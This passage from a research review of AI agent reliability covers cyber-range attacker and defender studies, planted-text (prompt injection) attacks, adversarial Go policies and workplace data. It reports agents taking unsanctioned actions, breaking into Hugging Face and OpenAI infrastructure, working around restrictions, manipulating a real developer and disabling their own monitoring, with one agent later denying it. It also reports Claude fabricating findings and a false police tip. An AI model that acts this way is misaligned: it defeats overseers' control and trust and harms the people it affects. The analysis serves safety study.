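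Ghifiardi concludes that repairs prevent attacks and decoys detect them. But the service had only one planted weakness, so once it was repaired, there was nothing left for decoys to prevent. Roh and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the defender doesn't know about a weakness that is still there.

Ghifiardi also found that decoys can catch the wrong agent. One legitimate agent already had the correct key but picked up the fake one and lost its access. A company that sets traps for intruders could therefore make its own agents fail.

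### AI defenders that change the network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested AI defenders that could act during the attack by blocking connections, changing passwords, cutting off machines and setting up decoys. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and received only an entry point. The defender had administrator access and, on the two most realistic networks, a map, monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start.

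The paper reports that defenders reduced attackers' success "to 0–55%". A later paper by the same group describes this as a reduction "by" 0–55%, which must be a slip, because some defenders stopped the attacker completely. The upper figure matches one company network, where the attacker took over 6 machines with a defender present and 11 without. It doesn't cover every arrangement in the study. On two simpler networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, pieces of hidden text that prove it reached a machine:

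| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

When the defender was on only one machine, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, because it could usually go around the defender. This is above the range the paper reports as its main result. A single defender with control of every machine stopped the attacker at a cost of as little as $1.31.

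The zeros on the 30-machine network are less impressive than they look because the defenders blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. A company can't do that to its customers, but the test didn't measure whether ordinary users could still work, only flags, time and cost. These runs also provide little evidence about recovery, since the attacker never got far enough to have progress to lose.

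The two most realistic networks are more informative. CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armies and governments, supplied both. One represents a technology company, and the other, which the researchers call "military", represents a healthcare provider and a government agency. The second defender in the table, alias2-mini, is a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

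| | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | 11 machines in 4h 11m | 6 machines in 12h 9m | 11 machines in 4h 45m |
| Military network | 16 machines in about 48h | none in 6h 53m | none in 4h 39m |

On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender replaced every password in the main account directory, which made the attacker's information out of date. The attack took three times as long, but the attacker found a current password in the defender's own monitoring system, which the defender had left poorly protected. So an agent can recover from outdated information, even against an opponent, if it can still reach the correct information.

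On the military network, the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for the next six hours to get back in and failed every time. On AISI's undefended ranges, by contrast, agents kept making progress as long as they had tokens left.

Both comparisons make the defenders look better than they were. The 11 machines taken on the undefended company network come from the better of two sessions. In the other, in which some machines crashed, the attacker took 6, the same as with a defender. The 48 hours on the undefended military network cover several sessions, whereas each defended run was a single session of less than seven hours. In three undefended sessions there, lasting 4 to 11 hours, the attacker took 3, 8 and 3 machines, so it is fairer to compare the defended result of none with a handful of machines than with 16.

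The attacker also made the defenders' job easier by setting off thousands of alerts, even though the researchers had told it to work quietly, so they think their results probably overstate how well defenders would detect a real intruder. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than the model before it, which suggests that this weakness has lasted.

The attacker became even noisier when it lost state. In sessions of more than eight hours, compaction removed passwords and findings from its context, so it rescanned machines it had already examined. Repeated scans waste time, and on a watched network each one also gives the defender another chance to notice the attacker. Saving findings to files reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

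Defenders are also long-running agents, and they make the same kinds of mistakes. On the company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, roughly a sixth of the time Opus 4.6 took, but it then did not change the important passwords. After four hours it changed the login settings on its own machine, locked itself out and could do nothing for the rest of the run.

### Twenty runs on two networks

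In June, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (*Synthetic APTs*, 2026) carried out 20 new runs on the same two networks. Opus 4.6 attacked in every run, imitating one of five known hacking groups. Either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini defended, again with a 30-minute head start. Each combination of network, hacking group and defender ran once, for about six hours.

The attacker won all ten runs on the company network and none of the ten on the military one:

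| | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
| Company network, machines lost in each run | 6, 3, 4, 2, 8 | 12, 6, 11, 10, 10 |
| Military network, machines lost in each run | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |

The split is slightly less clear than the paper suggests. The paper counts a run as a compromise if the attacker controls the whole domain or takes at least three machines, and as a defence if the attacker takes at most one. Two runs fell between these thresholds, with two machines lost. The paper scores the one on the company network as a compromise and the one on the military network as a defence. Even if one of these runs were scored the other way, chance could not plausibly explain the pattern.

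Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout was "the sole determinant of strategic outcome". The military network is divided into separate segments, so an intruder who gets into one can't easily reach the next. Several runs support this explanation. In one run on the military network, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses and the defender never noticed, but the attacker still took nothing. The attacker compromised the company network whichever model defended it.

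But the 20 runs compare only two networks, and these differ in more than layout. The company network's security tools had default passwords, and it reused some passwords. The military network had stronger passwords and limited repeated guessing at its outer edge. Changing the default passwords on security tools was the most effective defensive action, according to the paper. To separate the effect of layout from that of passwords, researchers would have to test the company network with strong passwords or the military one with weak ones.

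The defender affected how much the company lost. The company network lost an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended it and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. On the military network, we can't tell how much the defenders contributed, because none of the 20 runs left it undefended. The attacker had taken at least three machines there in each of the earlier undefended sessions, which lasted 4 to 11 hours, but it took none in nine of the ten defended runs. This suggests that defenders helped, although the attacker's instructions had changed between the two studies. Even so, who won probably depended mostly on which network was attacked.

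Detection alone did little to protect the defenders. The one that detected its attacker fastest, after eight minutes, still lost all 12 machines. In the retry calculation, detection ends the run, but on the company network the attacker often continued after the defender detected it, so an opponent limits the number of attempts only if it can act on what it detects.

Both studies have the same weaknesses. Alias Robotics built the attacking and defending software and one of the models. The studies ran most combinations only once and used the same attacking model in every defended run. Later models have clearly outperformed that model on AISI's ranges. These runs don't show whether a model that can solve Zero Energy would break through the military network's barriers or be just as noisy and get caught.

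### Defences in real companies

Neither study tested an agent against a human security team or the commercial security software that many companies use. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested that kind of software on an eight-machine laboratory network protected by Microsoft's Defender XDR, which can respond to an attack without human instructions. In early trials, Defender suspended accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacking program's actions, and several attack runs in a row produced almost no results.

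The open-source tools on the CYBER RANGES networks don't respond in this way, so a real company may be harder to attack than those tests suggest. But alerts from previous runs had built up and made the software that did respond unusually strict, so an intruder arriving for the first time might meet less resistance. Prinos and Brush, who work for the company that makes the attacking program, had to clear the alerts after each run before they could measure anything.

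Other research is less favourable to commercial defences. Prinos and Brush cite an assessment of eleven products in which most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks. They also cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of which came from real attacks. An AI defender in the ranges could treat a burst of alerts as a sign of the attacker, but a human team in a busy company has to find the attack among thousands of false alarms. We therefore can't assume that people would do better or worse than the AI defenders did.

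### Contests with agents on both sides

A defender that blocks everyone can win a test while making the network useless. Attack-and-defence contests prevent this by requiring each team to keep its own services running while it repairs them and tries to break into the other team's.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared models on contests of this kind and on tests of security knowledge. The models scored about 70% on the knowledge tests but succeeded only 20% to 40% of the time in the contests. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security is different from being able to attack and defend under pressure.

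That is probably true, but the size of the gap means little. The knowledge tests are largely multiple choice, so a guess is sometimes right. A contest score depends on the opponent, so if both teams improved equally, their scores might not change. Contest results also depended on the harness, which is the software around the model, and a good match between the two changed results by a factor of up to 2.6. The figures are from October 2025, and several stronger generations of models have appeared since.

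*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used such contests to compare how well AI agents attack and defend when defenders must keep services available. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, it found no statistically significant difference. That doesn't show that agents are equally good at both, because a limited number of contests could miss a small difference.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect contests to stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. If so, agents might keep failing against opponents even if they stop failing on undisturbed tasks. Nobody has shown this yet, and doing so would require repeated contests in which both sides move to newer models together. The results so far suggest that the two sides may not gain equally. On the two simpler networks, alias2-mini prevented about as many losses as Opus 4.6 when defending, but captured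 no flags when attacking. Defending those networks was apparently easier than attacking them, and a better model could not improve the defence.

### Text planted in what an agent reads

No attacking agent in these network tests was trained against the defence it faced. But AgentSnare did use simulated attackers to train the model that writes its decoys. Research on planted text shows that results depend heavily on which side can adapt.

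An opponent can hide instructions or false claims in a web page, an email or a file that an agent will read. This hostile feedback arrives through the same tools as legitimate information, so the agent has to decide from the content whether to believe it or act on it. For example, the former contractor could hide an instruction to skip the next batch in a customer record that the agent reads during the database migration.

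*CoDeL* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other and recorded how often planted instructions worked. It then repeated the training with one side frozen:

| Which side adapts | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only the defender | 40% | 0% |
| Both sides | 29% | 3% |
| Only the attacker | 27% | 66% |

When the attacks were fixed, their success rate fell below 5% within three rounds, and the defender had little left to learn from them. When the defence was fixed instead, the attacker more than doubled its success rate. A company that tested its agent only against the fixed attacks would think the problem was solved.

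The 3% is more encouraging, but it applies to the attacker that trained alongside the defender. The frozen defender in the last row was initially about as weak as an untrained one, so that row doesn't show how the finished defender would perform. A better test would freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it from scratch.

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) examined forged web content aimed at agents that search for information. The attack strategies developed over several rounds, and the later ones also worked against defences they had not been developed against. The paper separately counts cases in which an agent notices that its sources conflict but can't resolve the conflict. Those agents have completed the first step of recovery but not the next, which may be enough for an opponent who only wants the task to fail.

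### What happened in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a finished version of KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go. The opponent won more than 97% of its games when KataGo played at a superhuman level.

The opponent was not especially good at Go, but it beat KataGo by steering the game towards an unusual arrangement of stones that the program misjudged. Although the whole board was visible throughout, KataGo often rated its own position as winning until it was too late to save the stones. Human players learned the method and beat the program too.

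KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on such positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

CoDeL's training resembles the repeated rounds that failed in Go, which is a good reason to test it against a new attacker before trusting its 3%. The comparison has limits, because a language model can ask a person for help, check a second source or refuse to continue, and a Go program can't. An opponent in Go can also practise against an exact copy of its target over a huge number of games, while an intruder on a real network may get only one attempt.

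That last difference protects agents less than it seems to. Anyone can practise in private against a publicly available model, as AgentSnare did when it simulated attackers to train its decoys. An attack that exploits a weakness found this way may then succeed on the first real attempt against every agent that runs on the same model.

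## What agents do in real workplaces and real incidents

In benchmarks and cyber ranges, researchers choose the tasks and know what counts as success. In workplaces, people give agents whatever needs doing, sometimes without knowing whether it is possible, and the agents' mistakes affect real systems. AI companies have begun to publish records of this work, and reports of serious incidents describe a few cases in more detail.

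### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company measured its own agents. A separate AI agent examined the tasks researchers had delegated and judged whether each had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, used an updated method to compare how often agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

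| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With a constant hazard, doubling the task length would have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%, but agents finished 35% of the longer tasks. A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, as it can in METR's data. Errors in the estimated times would too, because if some "six-hour" tasks really take two hours, the success rates in the two rows will be closer than they should be.

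Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users (inference and serving). Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, counts the other 75% as failures, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

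The 79% may also overstate how well the agents detect problems. If most training runs go well, an agent that reports no problems will usually be right, even if it would miss a real one.

The September rules left out uncertain outcomes, which probably also raised the success rates. When an agent wrongly reports success and nobody notices, there may be no clear evidence of how the task turned out, so the failure may not be counted. Early intervention could have lowered the rates, because a researcher may interrupt an agent that was about to fix its own mistake.

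People still do much of the recovery work. In the six months before the September report, over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, yet in October its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. Human intervention helps explain the difference, because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

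According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", or large amounts of poor-quality output. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In METR's tests, models were similarly weaker at judgment than at tasks with checkable answers.

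Agents seem much better at finding out why software has broken. Colleagues told OpenAI that agents are excellent at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but diagnosing a fault is a large part of recovering from an error, and broken software usually produces plenty of feedback.

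An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having when someone checks its work. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but in October the company's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day.

Checking takes effort, though, and an early error can affect later work before anyone finds it. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day.

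### Benchmark hours and working hours

Naam thinks records like these show that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of tasks that agents can handle in real work. He compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those that benchmarks would predict. His Google data comes from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, to a METR horizon. For the same models, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The strongest model available on 1 September has a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

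Twelve minutes seems hard to square with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. But METR's original formula can turn OpenAI's two rows into rough horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each band:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's data | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures extend it to tasks far shorter than any in the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. Because success falls so slowly with length, a task has to be much shorter for agents to finish it 80% of the time.

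The trend also depends on the success rate chosen. Over seven months, the implied horizon grew 2.6-fold at a 50% success rate but barely changed at 80%. The growth at 50% amounts to one doubling every five months, fairly close to METR's 3.6 months. Naam, who uses 80%, reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. Both trends could be right if agents are getting better at long tasks while something other than length keeps causing failures on short ones.

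One of three objections Naam records to his own argument is that ECI may not be the best measure to convert from, and his numbers give this some support. The converted horizon for 1 September is 26.7 hours at 80% success, but the public models that Kinniment and colleagues measured directly in November reached about 27 hours at 50%. If METR's 80% horizons are still about a fifth of its 50% horizons, those models' 80% horizon would be five or six hours. The ratio to OpenAI's 12 minutes would then be about 27, not 133.

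Anthropic may also be far ahead of the other companies, and if so, data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable success rates. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. The 26% is a share of the work, so it can't be compared with a success rate. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that couldn't explain the 33-fold gap, which is between OpenAI's horizon and a benchmark estimate for the same model.

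The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was never real, or to fix a program without access to the part that is broken. If a share $q$ of tasks is impossible and the agent's success rate on the rest is $S(t)$, the recorded rate is

$$S_{\text{recorded}}(t) = (1-q)\,S(t)$$

This affects 80% horizons much more than 50% horizons. With $q$ at 10%, an agent must succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to score 80% overall. With $q$ above 20%, no agent could score 80% at any task length.

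But impossible tasks probably can't explain the whole gap. If a quarter of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, the same rough method would give an October horizon on the remaining tasks of nearly five hours at 50% success and about an hour at 80%. The benchmark estimate for the same models is over six hours at 80%.

Part of the gap may also arise because the two sets of estimates assume different workers. METR bases its hours on people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own engineers. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, a task it rates at two hours could take ten hours or more on METR's scale. At 50% success, OpenAI's data implies a task length of about 2.2 hours, compared with METR's 27. The difference in workers alone might explain that twelvefold gap.

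So agents seem less reliable in real work than the benchmark hours suggest when taken literally, but the largest ratios come from an uncertain conversion. If OpenAI's researchers attempted a random sample of the tasks they delegated, the results would show how long the tasks take a person and how many a person can finish at all.

### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed the tasks they assigned to agents between March and October. Such a change can make agents look better or worse than they are.

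As an invented example, suppose researchers delegate equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, all of similar length. Agents finish 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so their average is 35%. The next table shows two ways in which the average could mislead:

| | Share of tasks that are easy | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
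| Researchers learn what agents are good at | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Agents improve, and researchers try harder tasks | 10% | 80% | 30% | 35% |

In the second row, the average rises by 15 points although the agents are no better. In the third, the agents improve by 20 points on both kinds of task, but the average stays the same.

OpenAI's September report contains evidence for both effects. Researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the average. They were also using agents more to monitor training runs, which would tend to raise it, since agents later succeeded at that kind of task 79% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the rise from 23% to 46% how much of the improvement came from better agents. Rerunning the March tasks with the October agents would separate the effect of better agents from the effect of different tasks, at least where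 the task doesn't depend on a system that has since changed.

Records of delegated work also omit the work people never delegate. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take on any work people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to define. If he is right, agents could succeed at nearly every delegated task and the whole job would still depend on people. Narayanan notes that in Anthropic's figures, the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still 0%.

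He also cites his group's finding that agents doing open-ended research showed weaknesses in creativity and judgment, but he thinks developers could overcome these soon. His prediction rests more on how organisations work than on a fixed limit of the models. An agent can still fail at the boundary between tasks. In the database migration, someone can easily delegate converting the dates without thinking to have anyone check for different formats, such as the one the Boston office uses.

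### False findings in an espionage campaign

Incident reports show what agents do outside tests. In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using its model Claude to break into computer networks. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first documented autonomous cyberattack. According to the paper, Claude directed standard security-testing tools almost independently and compromised several networks at once, despite failings in its reasoning and methods.

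Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

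These are the same kind of false success that researchers have measured in simulated apps. In the decoy experiments, a defender planted the false evidence that misled the attacking agent, but Anthropic attributes these errors to Claude itself. An intruder that can't tell a working password from an invented one is likely to waste attempts and attract attention.

But the errors didn't stop the campaign. Anthropic reported that the attackers aimed at about thirty organisations and succeeded against a small number. If an agent had, say, a 10% chance of success against each of thirty independent targets, it would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. People also made a few important decisions in each attack, so they could discard a false finding before Claude acted on it. An agent far too unreliable for the database migration, where one wrong merge can do lasting damage, can still be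 useful to an attacker who needs only a few successes.

The account gives no rate more precise than "often", and the model is now more than a year old. It doesn't show whether newer models make fewer false claims in real attacks.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the incident, Patel (2026) calls the agents a swarm. Cotra was one of three people from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

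According to OpenAI's September report, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring to more of them.

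The incident shows that agents could get past barriers in two real organisations, which no success on a cyber range can show. It is much weaker evidence about persistence. We can't tell from the dates of OpenAI's response how long the agents had been working, how many of their attempts had failed, or whether they changed their approach after a setback. We also can't tell whether anyone was actively trying to keep them out at the time, so we can't conclude from this incident how agents fare against an active defender.

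OpenAI discovered the compromise only after it had happened, and then decided that its monitoring needed to cover more. The earlier monitoring may have had gaps, although a company might also extend monitoring that had worked.

Investigating the incident was also a long task. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models and warned that relying on AI could weaken their findings. Their warning fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that even the best AI judges usually miss the first mistake in a run. An AI would also be a poor independent check if it missed the same things as the agents it was investigating.

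### When an agent should have stopped

Most of the experiments on recovery reward an agent for getting past an obstacle. But some obstacles at work are there on purpose, and the right response to those is to stop or ask.

The Rundown AI gives an example of this from Anthropic. Claude carried out the first steps of recovery itself. It noticed that a data pipeline had broken, found the cause, and made and tested a repair. It then asked an engineer, who had the authority to decide, whether to put the repair into use.

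AISI reported in August 2026 that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests. In one such case, described in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Claude Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer. An agent that turns to a real person when the simulated route is closed has either misunderstood or disregarded the limits of its task.

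Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

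EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic actions. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and that one later denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested this might be benign over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

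A simple calculation shows why more persistence can bring more of these failures. Suppose an agent has run into a restriction. Each further attempt has a 10% chance of finding a permitted way round and a 2% chance of breaking a rule, and otherwise the agent is still stuck. These are the chances of each outcome, with invented numbers:

| | Gives up after 3 attempts | Gives up after 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
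| Finds a permitted route | 27% | 82% |
| Breaks a rule | 5% | 16% |
| Breaks a rule, when no permitted route exists | 6% | 45% |

The persistent agent completes three times as many tasks and breaks the rules three times as often. The danger is greatest when someone has closed every permitted route (last row). The only correct response is then to stop, but the persistent agent breaks a rule nearly half the time.

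A benchmark can hide this difference. Kaynar and colleagues let agents change a file's permissions to get past a refusal and counted this as a recovery, though in a real company it could be a breach. OpenAI's measure of success without intervention has the opposite problem. It counts against an agent that stops to ask, because the answer the agent needs is an intervention.

This kind of failure may not disappear as models become more capable. A more capable agent will find permitted routes more often, but it will also be able to get round restrictions that would have stopped a weaker one. Whether it does so depends on what its training rewarded. Rewarding only completed tasks would favour the persistent agent in the table, while rewarding agents for stopping or asking at a deliberate barrier would teach the distinction directly. Developers can also write clearer error messages. "Permission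 denied" could mean a misconfigured file or a firm rule, and stating which would leave the agent less to guess.

### Counting incidents

None of these reports gives a rate of failure for agents in ordinary use. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. To turn such a count into a rate, we would need to know how many runs could have produced an incident and what share of incidents people noticed:

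$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{incidents noticed}}{\text{runs} \times \text{share noticed}}$$

Eighty incidents would mean an escape rate of 0.08% if there were 100,000 such runs and staff noticed every escape, but 8% if there were 10,000 runs and staff noticed only one escape in ten.

AISI does give the number of runs, and its rate of 10 in 122, or about 8%, is probably within a few percentage points of the true rate under those conditions (the 95% interval is about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent). But the runs were security tests, and at least one of the models had no safety filters, so the rate is weak evidence about an agent that is tidying a database.

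Incident reports also probably underrepresent silent failures. People notice when an agent sets off alarms or breaks a website, but they may miss one that works around a restriction and then reports success, especially if the work looks right. Better monitoring can make the number of reported incidents rise even while agents are improving.

Even an incident outside the company can take a long time to surface. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went into the spam folder, and Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident.

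## Forecasts and arguments about whether the limits will last

We can now check several forecasts of how fast agents' time horizons would grow. Their accuracy matters because arguments about whether the limits will last are partly about whether recent growth will continue.

### How the forecasts have done

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) revisits its author's earlier view that there was a reasonable case for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so the eight-hour scenario was roughly half a year early.

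On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she allowed for a recent speed-up. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

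In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours. Compared directly with that figure, the January median was very close and the March guess was nearly four times too high. On the current trend, 27 hours would grow to only about 35 by 31 December.

But METR had to change its tasks between the forecasts and the result, because the old suite gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours and could not have settled either forecast. Cotra's March guess was about tasks like the old ones, which were easier. Given the slope that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025, a model that completes half of the new 27-hour tasks would need to complete about 76% of old-style tasks of that length to have a 100-hour horizon on the old kind. That difference is large but not implausible. Naam's conversion from other benchmarks also implies a 50% horizon above 100 hours, though it is not a direct measurement.

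ErnestScribbler estimates that a plausible error in the human times could also move the 27-hour figure to anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. So the January forecast did well against the number METR reported, and the March forecast remains unsettled.

Another analysis from early 2026 estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that developers had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing, and that once it took up a large share, it could grow only as fast as their total computing.

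METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, also amounts to about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November. A fair comparison would run old and new models on the same tasks. Both the models and the tasks changed between Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and the 27 hours in November, so the doubling time of about eight months that those figures imply is not good evidence of a slowdown.

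The slowdown might not come, partly because AI contributes to AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

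### The case that agents will overcome their failures

The optimistic case starts with how errors accumulate. Halving the rate of fatal errors doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that seemingly small gains on short tests can let a model finish much longer tasks.

This works if the errors are slips that greater accuracy would remove, but an agent also fails when a task requires something it can't do. Suppose an agent slips on 0.9% of steps and lacks the necessary skill on another 0.1%. It would complete half of its 69-step tasks. Cutting the slips tenfold would raise that length to about 365 steps, not 690, and removing every slip would raise it only to about 690.

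The all-or-nothing pattern in METR's repeated runs suggests that missing skills already cause many failures. Models gain new skills, but the arithmetic provides no way to predict how fast.

Optimists can also point to training, because where software can check the result, an agent that repairs its mistakes earns the reward more often than one that doesn't. Some support comes from *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), in which the research organisation Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: METR's horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch AI's general index. Reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. These measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

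The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained models for such conditions. If so, progress may be slower in work that allows few retries. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change.

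Faster progress on checkable tasks also doesn't show that agents are learning to recover. In *ReflectPO*, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's score but hardly changed how many of its mistakes it fixed. A reward for the final result encourages an agent both to avoid mistakes and to fix them, and avoiding them may be easier to learn. Larger models may learn more about recovery from the same reward.

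The most striking part of the optimistic case is how quickly models have beaten benchmarks. Models nearly saturated METR's original suite within a year, and two models beat Zero Energy almost at once. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.

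Software can check the results of all these tests, so agents' success on them is weaker evidence about other work. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It also found that time horizons grew exponentially in several fields outside its main suite, but from very different starting levels. An agent may therefore improve steadily in a field and still be years from being useful in it.

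Cotra argues that if agents could consistently finish 80-hour tasks, they could keep making progress on projects of any size, including those too long for any current test. Debugging one fault may be an hour-long task that nobody can usefully divide, but most year-long software projects consist of many shorter tasks. Some agents could act as managers and pass pieces of a project to others, so no single agent would need to hold the whole project in its context.

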